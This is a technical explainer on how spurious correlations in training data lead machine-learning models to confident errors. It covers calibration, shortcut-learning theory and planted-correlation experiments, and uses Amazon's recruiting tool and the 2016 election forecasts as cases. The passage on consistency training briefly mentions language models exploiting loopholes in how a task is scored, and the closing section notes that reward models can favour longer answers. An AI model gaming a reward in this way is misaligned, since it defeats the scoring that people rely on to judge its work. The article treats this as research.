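# Spurious correlations in training data: how they produce confident errors, with Amazon's recruiting tool and the 2016 US election forecasts as cases

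## What counts as a spurious correlation, and as a confident error

A spurious correlation is a link between two things that appears in a body of data and misleads whoever relies on it. A machine-learning model is a program that uses correlations in past examples to predict something. If it learns a spurious one, it can perform well while new cases resemble the old ones, then fail when they don't, sometimes giving its wrong answer a probability of 95 percent or more. People often illustrate the danger with a recruiting tool that Amazon built and abandoned, and with the forecasts of the 2016 US presidential election. One of these cases fits the description better than the other, and explaining why requires a few more terms.

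### A classifier and its probabilities

*The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) retells a stock example from the field, a model that tells cows from camels in photographs. The photographs the model learns from are its training data. Each has a label, the recorded answer that the model is trained to predict, which here is "cow" or "camel". A feature is any information about a photograph that the model can use, such as a hump, the length of a neck or the colour of the ground. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels as closely as it can. The finished model then predicts labels for photographs that have none.

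The developers want a program that recognises the animal wherever it stands. The data don't include this intended concept, only pictures and labels. Since people mostly photograph camels in deserts and cows in pastures, a model that classifies by the colour of the ground matches the labels nearly as well as one that classifies by the animal.

Classifiers typically give a probability for every possible class, according to *CalArena* (2026), a benchmark study of calibration methods. The model computes a score for each class, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, say 0.95 for camel and 0.05 for cow. The model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its chosen answer.

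### When a probability deserves belief

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. If a well-calibrated model makes 100 predictions at 90 percent, about 90 of them come true. A model is overconfident by 20 points if only 70 come true, and underconfident if 98 do.

By this standard, a single confident error is little evidence of a fault. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes 100 predictions at 90 percent confidence will get about ten wrong. Errors are grounds for suspicion when they occur more often than the stated confidence implies, or when they cluster in one recognisable kind of case.

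Models often make more errors than their confidence implies. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 language models from 2024 and 2025 to state a probability with each answer. On average, the models gave their favoured answers a probability of 88 percent and were right 79 percent of the time. The gap depended heavily on difficulty. When the models had to guess a person's age at death to within a year, knowing only the person's sex and an age they had already reached, average confidence was 34.2 percent and the true chance of success was 9.6 percent. On easy science questions, most of the models were underconfident. These stated probabilities need not equal the ones a classifier computes internally, but for those too, *h-calibration (2025)* cites evidence that modern neural networks tend towards overconfidence more than older,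 shallower ones did.

Errors concentrated in one kind of case are harder to see, because calibration describes groups of predictions. *Geometric Calibration and Neutral Zones for Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Class Classification* (2025) points out that a model can give the same 70 percent confidence to an easy example and a hard one and still be right about 70 percent of the time overall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the training data contain 500 cows, 475 on grass and 25 on sand, and 500 camels, 475 on sand and 25 on grass. A model that uses only the ground will answer "camel" for every sandy picture and "cow" for every grassy one, each with a confidence of 475/500, or 95 percent. It will be right 95 percent of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated on fresh photographs from the same source. But it gets every cow on sand wrong at 95 percent confidence, so on a farm in a dry region where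 the cows all stand on sand, it would misclassify the whole herd.

A model is therefore calibrated for a particular population, and can lose that calibration when the population changes. Developers hold back some examples to test a model before release. But Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, note that these examples often contain the same misleading link as the training data, so accuracy looks high until the model is used in a new setting. A calibration check on those examples would be misleading for the same reason.

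### Two meanings of "spurious"

Statisticians call a correlation spurious when neither thing causes the other. Such a correlation can arise by chance or from a common cause. In 16 consecutive US presidential elections up to 2000, the result of a particular Washington Redskins football game happened to match whether the sitting president's party kept the White House, but the rule failed in 2004, 2012 and 2016. Tides and the brightness of the night are correlated because both follow the phase of the moon, but as Bell and Wang remark, changing the tide would not change how bright the night is. Changing one thing to see whether the other changes is the usual test of causation.

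Machine-learning researchers can seldom run the test, because their data are a snapshot of the world, and most of them mean something else by "spurious." *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), which proposed a training method meant to ignore spurious correlations, uses the word for any past correlation that we shouldn't expect to continue unchanged. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 papers on the subject and found that 12 relied on a causal definition. Far more objected to correlations that fail on new data (126) or are irrelevant to the task (104). Papers also objected to correlations that do harm (80) or that a human would not use (53), and many gave several of these reasons.

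The two senses often cover the same links, but they differ when a link is non-causal yet dependable. The brightness of the night, for example, would predict tides quite well without causing them. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of symptoms, which do not cause an illness, though doctors still use them to diagnose it.

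Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, compared models trained only on features that almost certainly cause the outcome with models trained on all available features. They used 16 prediction tasks, such as predicting income, diabetes and voting, each with data from several populations, and tested the models on a population absent from the training data. The models trained on all available features were more accurate in every task.

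Machlanski and colleagues looked at the three datasets with the largest gaps and offered an explanation: many of the non-causal features there had kept nearly the same relation to the outcome from one population to the next. They showed the effect with artificial data, generated by the rule

y = ax + s(b·r) + noise,

where x is the cause of the outcome y, r is a set of non-causal features, a and b are fixed weights, and s is a switch. They trained every model with s = 1. When the test data also had s = 1, the model that used all the features won. When they set s = −1, which reverses the non-causal links, the model that used only x won. So dropping non-causal features pays when those features are going to shift, and costs accuracy when they are not. They also found that some of the features Nastl and Hardt had classed as causal, such as place of birth in the income task, shifted a good deal,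 which suggests either a wrong classification or some hidden factor behind the link.

Even a stable correlation can be considered spurious. Much online abuse targets minority groups, so the correlation between mentions of those groups and toxic comments is real and lasting. A filter that relies on it will penalise harmless posts that mention those groups, and Bell and Wang count this among the harms that lead researchers to object to a correlation.

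For judging a hiring tool or an election forecast, the most useful definition of a spurious correlation is an association between a feature and the label that holds in the data but does not reflect the intended concept, and may fail elsewhere. The data alone cannot show whether a correlation is spurious in this sense, because the intended concept depends on what the makers wanted the model to learn. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, similarly concludes that nearly every word in a text correlates with nearly every label to some degree, so someone who knows the subject has to decide which of those correlations are a threat.

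### Three ways data mislead

*Some groups are missing or rare in the training data.* For example, some voice assistants fail to respond to the accents of minority speakers because the model had few examples of such speech to learn from, and what it learned from other speakers does not work for these accents.

Collecting more data from a missing group may help less than people expect. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) altered the training data in seven datasets, five tabular and two of medical images. They deleted some or all of the disadvantaged group, or switched some of its favourable labels to unfavourable ones, and then tested the models on unaltered data. Deleting people led to less discrimination than the literature usually assumes. Wrong labels did more damage, especially in combination with proxies, which are features that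 reveal a person's group. This result applies to models that make predictions about individuals. A survey estimates a total, so a missing group shifts the estimate directly if its members differ from everyone else.

*The label is a poor stand-in for the intended concept.* Medical bills are a common but poor measure of how ill someone is. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) examined a widely used program that was meant to find patients with complex health needs but actually predicted their health care costs. At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains that white patients were more likely to seek treatment than equally sick Black patients, and so had higher costs. Correcting the disparity would have raised the percentage of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7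 to 46.5. The program could have made this mistake even if it had predicted costs perfectly. The same problem arises in criminal justice, where re-arrest depends partly on where the police patrol, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) observes. It also arises in hiring, as *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) includes "merit" among the abstract concepts that datasets represent only through proxies.

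*A third factor drives both feature and label.* Ice cream sales and drownings rise together because hot weather increases both. In medicine the third factor is often the hospital. Delzer and Bender describe a model for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays that relied on markers in the images. Both the markers and the share of patients with pneumonia differed between hospitals, so the markers helped predict the label without showing anything about a patient's lungs.

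In an absurd example reported by Dartmouth Health, researchers it led trained models to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. The models did better than chance, though the hospital's description of their accuracy as surprising is generous. Medical Independent (2025) gives the scores as 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. It lists differences in X-ray equipment among the likely confounders.

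### The two cases

Amazon's recruiting tool was a trained text model that used the words in résumés as features. Nearly everything public about it comes from one 2018 Reuters report. The mostly male training data is an incomplete explanation for why the tool marked down women, though it is the usual one, and Bell and Wang repeat it. Even if nine-tenths of the résumés came from men, gender would not be correlated with the label if men and women succeeded at the same rate. For a model to learn to count signs of being a woman against an applicant, women's résumés must have been labeled successful less often than men's. The explanation therefore depends on what the tool's label was.

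The 2016 forecasts were statistical models that turned polls into a probability of winning. Most made Hillary Clinton the favourite, some overwhelmingly, but Donald Trump won. Pollsters and forecasters published their numbers, and often their methods, so the forecasts are well documented. They are a looser example of spurious correlation, because a lead in the polls does track support among voters, which is what polls are meant to measure. The suspected faults were that too few people from some groups of voters answered the polls, and that forecasters were too confident in a small lead.

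Amazon's tool looks like a clear example of a model using a misleading feature, but the public account contains no probabilities, so nobody can say how confident its errors were. The election forecasts did give probabilities, but it is unclear whether any correlation in them was spurious.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory shows what must happen if its assumptions hold. For instance, a predictor built on the true causes provably has the best worst-case performance, provided that the data include every cause and the causes keep working in the same way. Nastl and Hardt doubt that ordinary datasets meet these conditions, though they do not dispute the proof. Experiments can settle questions of cause because the researchers plant the misleading link themselves, but a planted link may be stronger or cleaner than those in real data.

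A case report establishes that a failure happened, but rarely how often such failures happen. When the system is secret and discontinued, as Amazon's is, outsiders cannot rerun it to test rival explanations. Reviews after an event usually have far more material, but the event happened only once. An outcome with a 10 percent chance happens about one time in ten, so one election cannot show that a 90 percent forecast was badly calibrated. Reviewers can learn more by comparing many state polls with state results, although polls that err together provide fewer independent tests than there are polls.

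An audit is a systematic check of either a dataset or a model's outputs. An audit of the data can find a correlation but can't show whether a given model uses it. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) gives an example from a standard collection of sentence pairs, where the task includes deciding whether one sentence contradicts the other. The odds that the label is "contradiction" are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears as when it does not. To test whether a model relied on such patterns, Ravuru and Srivastava removed suspect ones from the sentences while keeping the meaning, and checked whether the model's probabilities changed. Of ten patterns, one language model relied on nine, and another trained on the same data relied on six.

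## Theory: why training rewards a misleading feature and grows sure of it

Training searches for the settings that give a model the lowest average error on past examples. For a classifier that outputs probabilities, the usual measure of error is log loss, also called cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. The loss is 0.05 if that probability was 95 percent, 0.69 if it was 50 percent, and 3.0 if it was 5 percent. The training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set how much each feature counts, to lower the average loss.

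Any feature that helps predict the label will lower the training loss. The loss doesn't depend on why the feature helps, so training gives the feature weight in the same way whether it causes the label, results from it or is correlated with it by chance. An invented hiring record shows when training on mostly male data leads to a penalty for women.

### An invented hiring record

Suppose a company has records of 1,000 past applicants, 800 men and 200 women. The word "women's", as in "women's rugby team", appears on 50 of the women's résumés and on none of the men's. The company hired women whose résumés included the word at the same rate as other women. A model has to predict the label "was hired" from this word alone.

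| Résumés | Number | Hired, if the rate was 20% for both sexes | Hired, if the rate was 20% for men and 10% for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| With "women's" | 50 | 10 (20%) | 5 (10%) |
| Without it | 950 | 190 (20%) | 175 (18.4%) |

If the company hired men and women at the same rate, the word doesn't help predict the label and gets a weight of zero, even though men outnumber women four to one. But a small group's hiring rate varies more by chance. If each of the 50 applicants had an independent 20 percent chance of being hired, the company would still hire five or fewer of them about one time in twenty, and the model would learn a penalty from that chance result.

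If the company hired women at half the rate of men, the word becomes informative. The odds of an event are its chance of happening divided by its chance of not happening. With the word, the odds of being hired are 5 to 45, or 0.111, and without it they are 175 to 775, or 0.226. The word therefore multiplies the odds by 0.49. Many models add up evidence as log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, and on that scale the word's weight is −0.71. A model that gives everyone an 18 percent chance has an average loss of 0.4714, and using the word lowers it to 0.4701. This reduction is tiny, but it is enough for training to give the word a negative weight.

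The resulting model is well calibrated about past hiring decisions. It gives applicants with the word a 10 percent chance, and the company did hire 10 percent of them. If the women were as able as the men, the model is wrong about ability, and checking it against these records won't reveal the error, because they contain only hiring decisions.

A different design penalizes the word even if the company hired men and women at the same 20 percent rate. Suppose the developers keep only the résumés of the 200 people hired and score new applicants by how closely their résumés match. The word appears on 10 of the 200, or 5 percent, and is absent from the other 95 percent. If the score multiplies together how common each feature is among the hires, including the word divides an applicant's score by 19. The word is just as rare among the 800 rejected applicants, 40 of whom used it, so comparing the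 two groups would cancel the penalty. A model built only on past hires can't make that comparison. It marks down anything unusual, including a rare and valuable skill, so the male majority is enough by itself to put women at a disadvantage.

### Deleting the word

Suppose the company hired 10 percent of female applicants, and its developers delete "women's" from every résumé to remove the penalty. Another term, say the name of a sport, appears on 40 women's résumés and 10 men's. The company hired four of those women and two of those men, so the odds of being hired are 6 to 44 with the term and 174 to 776 without it. The model therefore gives the term a weight of −0.50. This one proxy restores about 70 percent of the penalty on the log-odds scale and also applies it to the ten men.

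If the developers deleted the sport, the model would just use another proxy for gender, perhaps a college or a turn of phrase. As long as the label differs by gender and the remaining features partly reveal gender, using them lowers the average loss. The developers would have to delete every such feature to prevent this, including some that carry real information about the work. Amazon's edits to particular terms had the same limit.

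### Five clues that are really one

Real résumés contain many proxies, which tend to occur together. Suppose five terms each have the counts just given, and all five appear on the same 50 résumés. The company hired 12 percent of those applicants, so 12 percent is the right prediction.

Naive Bayes, an old and simple method of classifying text, gives about 2 percent. It treats every term as independent evidence once the label is fixed, so it works out a weight for each term separately and adds them up. It measures each term against all applicants, which makes each weight −0.48 instead of −0.50. The sum starts from the log-odds of the overall 18 percent hiring rate:

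−1.52 + 5 × (−0.476) = −3.90, or a chance of 2.0 percent.

These terms help predict hiring only because they indicate gender. Even if an applicant were known to be a woman, her estimated chance of being hired should not fall below 10 percent. Naive Bayes counts gender five times, which turns a modest disadvantage into near-certain rejection.

Logistic regression fits all its weights together and partly avoids the mistake. When the five terms always appear as a set, it gives the set a combined weight of −0.50 and correctly predicts 12 percent. But if the terms occur independently within each gender, so that almost nobody has all five, it gives each term a weight of about −0.35 and predicts a chance of about 4 percent for a rare résumé with all five. The true chance levels off at 10 percent once the applicant's gender is clear, while the model's log-odds fall by the same amount with each added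 term. Forecasters face a related problem when they combine polls from many states and treat the errors as independent.

### Where the confidence comes from

Double counting is one source of excessive confidence. Another is that weights can keep growing after a model already fits its data. With a single word, the growth stops because five of the 50 applicants with "women's" got the job, and a penalty beyond −0.71 would raise the loss on those five by more than it lowered the loss on the other 45. But a model with thousands of words as features can usually find some combination that puts all 1,000 applicants on the correct side. The loss then keeps falling as the weights grow. Doubling them all turns a 90 percent prediction into one of nearly 99 percent and cuts the loss on that example from 0.105 to 0.012, without changing any classification. Developers limit the growth by stopping training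 early or by adding regularisation, a penalty on large weights.

A third source of overconfidence is reliance on one feature when several are available. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, by Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), argues that a network ought to be highly confident only when all the predictive features agree. In the paper's constructed datasets, networks used only the simplest feature, so their confidence stayed high even when the other features pointed the opposite way. Similarly, a classifier should be less confident about a camel-shaped animal on grass, because the shape and the ground suggest different labels, but one that uses only the ground will stay confident.

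Ordinary testing can catch some of this overconfidence. If growing weights lead a model to assign 99 percent probability to predictions that come true 90 percent of the time, the gap will appear on held-out examples, and developers can scale the probabilities down. But the same check misses confidence that comes from a skew in the records, as it did with the cows and camels.

### Why held-out tests miss the fault

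In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test examples from the same source as the training data but fails on systematically different ones. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the positions changed, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to classify by location.

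At least three rules solve the original task: look at the shape, look at the location, or count the white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three get the same score on a test with the same arrangement, so the score cannot show which one the network learned. People expect it to use shape, but the data don't encode that expectation. The model's design also affects which rule it can learn. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same pattern detectors all over an image, could not have used location in this way.

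More data of the same kind rarely helps. A larger dataset makes chance patterns less likely, such as an unlucky run of five hires among 50 women, but systematic links remain. With a million applicants and the same unequal hiring rates, the weight on "women's" would still be −0.71, and the estimate would be more precise.

Testing each subgroup separately is a better check. Researchers often report worst-group accuracy, a model's accuracy on the subgroup where it does worst. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, trained bird classifiers on small subsets of one dataset and found that models with similar average accuracy could have very different worst-group accuracy. The check works only if somebody has named the right groups and the labels are right. In the hiring example, it would mislead. The model gives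 women whose résumés lack the word "women's" an 18.4 percent chance of being hired, while the company hired 10 percent of them. An auditor who compared the predictions with the records would conclude that the model was too generous to these women.

Even a careful calibration check may not hold under new conditions. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs, varying only the random numbers that set some of the starting weights. The calibration curves they plotted for two of the models were nearly identical on the four camera types in the training data but markedly different on a fifth. A hospital that tested these two models only on the first four types could not have known which to trust on the fifth.

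### Why the misleading feature wins when a better one is available

The hiring model lacked a good measure of applicants' ability. It is harder to explain why an image classifier relies on the ground in a photograph when the animal's shape would be enough to identify it. Theorists have several explanations, each proved under narrow assumptions.

Neural networks tend to rely on simple features. Shah and colleagues count a feature as simpler if the boundary that separates the classes with it needs fewer straight pieces. They studied data with two features that each predict the label perfectly. One cut separates the classes on the first feature, while the second needs two cuts because the classes lie in alternating bands. They proved that a network with one hidden layer, trained in the standard way, ends up relying almost entirely on the first feature. In related experiments, networks still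 favored the simple feature when it was right only 95 percent of the time and every complex feature was always right.

Linking this result to spurious correlations requires a further assumption, that misleading features are usually the simple ones. Shah and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis. It is plausible for grass and sand, but hard to test in general. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial images because the field lacked a general, rigorous definition of a feature. They supply one for networks with one hidden layer. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that a preference for simple features can disadvantage a group even in balanced data, if that group's examples are more complex for the model.

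Another explanation is that a feature learned early can slow the learning of others. Under log loss, the gradient from each example, which determines how much the example changes the weights, is proportional to the probability that the model still gives to the wrong answer. An example that the model gets right with 50 percent confidence has a gradient fifty times as large as one it gets right with 99 percent. If the colour of the ground is enough for the model to classify most photographs correctly with 99 percent confidence early on, little gradient remains for learning the shape of the animal. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for the way common features slow the learning of rarer ones.

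In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) turned the idea into a theorem. They define one feature as starving another if strengthening the first reduces the trained model's response to the second. They proved that this happens when the features differ in strength and the training process couples them. The proof covers two classes, two features and a very wide network whose output changes almost linearly with its weights. In a small demonstration, they moved two clouds of points slightly apart, so that a straight line could just separate them. The network then ignored one of the two coordinates and was very confident, although its boundary ran close to the points. Longer training and the usual penalties on large weights didn't help, but a penalty on large outputs, which acts directly on confidence, did. They also note that starving the other features can keep a model from fitting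 noise if the dominant feature stays reliable.

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, looked for an explanation that didn't require the misleading feature to be simpler than the true one. They studied tasks that should be easy, in which the true feature predicts the label perfectly and its distribution never changes. The misleading feature takes only two values and, within each class, is unrelated to the true one. Linear classifiers still go wrong on these tasks, for a geometric reason and a statistical one.

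The geometric reason is that separating many varied examples takes larger weights than separating a few. Nagarajan and colleagues observed this in standard image datasets and took it as given. Training of this kind tends towards the smallest weights that separate the classes by a fixed margin. It is therefore cheaper to let the background sort the majority and to use the true feature, with smaller weights, for the exceptions. Let r be the size of the weights that the exceptions alone require, divided by the size that the whole dataset requires. The weight w on the background then satisfies

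1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1.

If r is 0.04, w is at least 0.6. Reversing the background subtracts 2w, or at least 1.2, from a margin of about 1, so the model misclassifies the example. As exceptions become more common, r approaches 1 and the upper limit on w falls to zero.

The statistical reason is that training stops before the model has unlearned its early reliance on the background. At the start, all examples affect the weights about equally, so the weight on the background grows in proportion to 2p − 1, where p is the share of examples whose background matches the label. At p = 0.95, it initially grows 90 percent as fast as the weight on a perfect feature of the same scale would. Later training can undo this, but by then each example changes the weights less, and the background's share of the output falls only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is training time. Increasing t from one thousand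 to one million roughly halves that share. To separate this effect from the geometric one, Nagarajan and colleagues copied the majority images until they outnumbered the exceptions ten to one. Copying changes the proportions without adding any new images to separate, and networks trained on the result relied more on the planted feature. They also proved that, in their easy tasks, linear models do not rely on the misleading feature when the data has neither the geometric nor the statistical skew. They conclude that no single mechanism explains the failure, even in the simplest cases.

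### Newer results

Regularisation holds down a model's weights, and with them its confidence, but it can also make the model rely more on a misleading feature, as Bombari and Mondelli (2025) show in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*. They measure this reliance by replacing the true feature, such as swapping a boat for a truck in a picture of blue water, and checking how far the output still varies with the original label. For linear regression on normally distributed data, where the label depends only on the true feature and noise, they prove that a model without regularisation learns essentially no such reliance when there are far more examples than features.

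Regularisation makes a model rely on the misleading feature because shifting some weight onto it from the true feature reduces the penalty. The usual penalty is the sum of the squared weights, so a weight of 1 on one feature gives a penalty of 1, while a weight of 0.5 on each of two near-copies gives a penalty of only 0.5. Bombari and Mondelli proved that the amount of regularisation with the lowest error on data from the same source lies in the range where more regularisation still increases this reliance. Developers who tune a model for its best held-out score would therefore be choosing some dependence on the misleading feature, and that dependence would improve the score.

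*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyzes a network with one hidden layer throughout training, without the linear approximation that Pezeshki and colleagues used. The inputs are long strings of +1s and −1s. The correct label depends on whether the first two entries differ, so neither entry alone predicts it. The third entry matches the label in most examples. The network learns the third entry first, at an exponential rate. Once it uses that entry to classify most examples by a wide margin, learning slows and the true rule stays suppressed. Accuracy approaches 100 percent on examples where the third entry matches the label and zero on the rest, after about as many examples as would be enough to learn the true rule if the third entry were uninformative.

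The complete proof assumes an extreme correlation, in which the share of exceptions shrinks towards zero as the strings get longer. For a fixed share of exceptions, LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence of a milder outcome, in which the network eventually learns the true rule but also keeps the misleading one in a separate set of neurons. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) assumes a similar division, with one true feature, one shortcut and a separate group of neurons for each. That assumption looks reasonable for the milder case, but it leaves out the competition between features that drives the extreme one.

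*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) finds that, in linear networks, shortcuts correspond to the directions in the data that training responds to most strongly, and that they contribute more than other features to the trained model's output. In experiments with more complex networks on real data, the shortcuts predicted the label less well than the true features but were easier for the network to extract. At least for the datasets tested, these results support what Shah and colleagues could only suppose.

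### When the data do not decide

All these accounts describe a pull towards the misleading feature. D'Amour and colleagues describe a different situation, which they call underspecification, where the data favour no particular model and an arbitrary detail of training decides which one is learned. The five résumé terms that always appear together are a small example. The data fix their total weight at −0.50, but every past applicant gets the same score whether one term carries all of it or each carries −0.10. The score of a future applicant who uses only one of the terms depends heavily on how the weight is divided.

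Their clearest example is a standard epidemic model rather than a neural network. The model has a transmission rate β and an average length of infection D. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early data can be used to estimate that difference but not β or D separately. A fast-spreading disease with short infections and a slower one with long infections fit the first weeks equally well. The resulting forecasts of the peak differ by orders of magnitude, and the forecast depends on the value of D at which the fitting procedure happened to start.

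D'Amour and colleagues found the same looseness in language models. They took five copies of BERT, a widely used model, that differed only in their random starting numbers, and trained each copy 20 times to score how similar two sentences are. All 100 resulting versions did the task about equally well. To look for gender stereotypes, they compared how similar each version rated "a woman is walking" and "a man is walking" to the same sentence about a doctor, a nurse or another worker. They correlated the difference with the real share of women in each occupation. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across versions and was only weakly related to accuracy. Doing the task well didn't require strong reliance on gender, and developers could have picked a less stereotyped version with little loss of accuracy if they had tested for it.

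This only partly helps in the hiring example. Retraining might shift the penalty from one proxy to another, but the label itself differs by gender, so the most accurate predictor of past decisions has to use gender in some form. D'Amour and colleagues call such cases structural failures. Fixing them requires changing the label or the goal rather than choosing among equally accurate models.

### What theory alone cannot show

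The proofs show that ordinary training can make a model rely confidently on a misleading feature even without a programming error, but they don't show how often this happens. Most assume one true feature and one misleading one, already separated and labelled, in a linear model or a network with one hidden layer. A résumé has thousands of overlapping features, and nobody can predict which of them a large network will learn easily.

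We also can't determine from theory whether a given model uses a given correlation. In the sentence-pair tests described earlier, BERT relied on cues for "contradiction" that RoBERTa ignored. Ravuru and Srivastava found that their models for classifying reviews as positive or negative used none of the suspect patterns, and that training designed to remove those patterns brought no improvement.

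## Laboratory experiments with planted correlations

Researchers can test whether a spurious correlation misleads a model by planting one in its training data. They pick a feature that has nothing to do with the task, arrange the data so that the feature usually appears with one label, and train the model as usual. Then they test it on examples where the feature appears with a different label. If these examples are otherwise like the ones where the correlation holds, any fall in accuracy comes from the planted feature.

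### Birds on the wrong background

The standard example is an image set called Waterbirds. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made it by pasting birds from photographs onto pictures of water or land and labelling each bird a waterbird or a landbird. In the training set, 95 percent of waterbirds are on water and 95 percent of landbirds are on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land.

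After training on these pictures, ResNet50, a widely used image network, classified 97.3 percent of new pictures correctly on average, but only 60.0 percent in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. The exceptions are so rare that errors on them barely affect the average. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2 percent of the training set, so if the new pictures had the same proportions, a model could misclassify all of them and lose only about one percentage point of average accuracy.

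By the end of training, the network classified every training picture correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. It had apparently memorised those 56 without learning enough from them to recognise new pictures of waterbirds on land. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early, the network got only 7.1 percent of the training pictures in its worst group right, and 6.7 percent of the new ones, while its average on new pictures was still 93.8 percent. A much heavier penalty on large weights also lowered accuracy in the worst group, to 21.3 percent, with an average of 95.7 percent. Both results agree with the theory that the network learns the background first and that regularisation can increase reliance on it.

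Sagawa and colleagues ran the same test on two datasets without planted correlations. The first had 162,770 celebrity photographs, only 1,387 of them showing blond men, and the model had to tell blond hair from dark. Its accuracy was 94.8 percent on average but 41.1 percent in its worst group. On the second dataset, the sentence pairs in which words like "never" are correlated with contradiction, the model scored 82.5 percent on average and 65.7 percent in its worst group.

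A smaller training set can widen the gap between average and worst-group accuracy. When Dharmasiri and colleagues trained models on smaller and smaller random samples of Waterbirds, average accuracy stayed high while worst-group accuracy dropped substantially.

### Planted links in text

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, planted a correlation between mentions of ambiance and positive sentiment in restaurant reviews. From a public collection, they kept only the positive reviews that mention ambiance and the negative reviews that don't, which left 4,038. They used half of these to train language models of 7 to 70 billion parameters (adjustable weights) to rate a review's sentiment from 0 to 4. They then tested the models on 4,279 reviews that break this pattern and measured how often a model's rating followed the mention of ambiance instead of the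 review's sentiment.

Unlike Waterbirds, which has a few exceptions to the correlation that could correct the model, these training reviews have none, so a model that relies only on ambiance fits them as well as one that uses the whole review.

Africa and Mani tested whether consistency training, which teaches a model to give similar answers across rewordings or repeated attempts, would remove bad habits. It made no systematic difference to the models' reliance on ambiance. With five methods that train a model on its own answers, reliance fell in about half of 173 runs, and the average change was under four points. With two methods that train for agreement more directly, reliance rose by an average of 9.5 points for one and fell by an average of 13.2 for the other, but individual runs varied too much to rule out chance. The same two methods sharply reduced another fault, exploiting loopholes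 in how a task is scored. A model that always follows the ambiance rule is already consistent, so there was little reason to expect consistency training to expose the rule. The experiment also can't show how readily models learn to rely on ambiance, because Africa and Mani excluded the runs in which they didn't.

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, planted a less obvious feature, the order of the parts of speech in a sentence. They took facts from Wikipedia about places, people, organisations and creative works, and gave each kind of fact its own sentence pattern. They kept the wording vague so that it gave no hint of the subject. For example, one sentence said that a place "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" a country. They trained three sizes of OLMo-2, an open language model, on 21,606 such examples. Then they changed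 either the words or the pattern and asked the models to complete the facts.

| Size of model | Usual pattern, original words | Usual pattern, key words replaced by antonyms | Pattern from another kind of fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 93% | 90% | 42% |
| 7 billion | 92% | 90% | 51% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 93% | 40% |

Reversing the meaning of key words hardly affected the models' accuracy, while switching to the sentence pattern used for another kind of fact roughly halved it. The words still mattered, because accuracy fell to 24 percent or less when Shaib and colleagues filled the usual pattern with random words of the right parts of speech. Larger models were more accurate on ordinary paraphrases (84 percent for the largest and 53 percent for the smallest), but they were no less dependent on the pattern.

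Shaib and colleagues also tested finished models on prompts from a public training collection, but this evidence is weaker. The models judged whether short messages were positive or negative, using prompts with key words replaced by synonyms. OLMo-2 scored 85 percent on familiar prompts and 48 percent on unfamiliar ones, while GPT-4o scored 69 and 36 percent. But a prompt counted as familiar if the model had answered correctly with its original wording. Whatever caused the original failures, a model is more likely to succeed with a reworded prompt if it succeeded with the original, so some of the drop follows from the sorting alone. Shaib and colleagues call the GPT-4o results speculative because they could not confirm that OpenAI had trained the model on this collection.

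Ravuru and Srivastava edited natural patterns out of sentences instead of planting new ones. They first tested each pattern on examples where it appeared with a label other than its associated one, and kept it only if the model still leaned towards the associated label. One language model then made the edits, a short program confirmed that the pattern was gone, and a second language model checked that the meaning had not changed. That last check is the weak point of the method, since an edit that subtly changed the meaning would also shift the classifier's probabilities.

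### Reward models

Developers commonly train chatbots with the help of a reward model, a program that scores answers and learns to do so from pairs in which people preferred one answer to the other. The usual formula turns two scores, r₁ and r₂, into a probability that people would prefer the first answer:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

A gap of 3 between the scores means a probability of 95 percent. If people in the training data mostly chose the longer answer, length alone can produce a gap that large.

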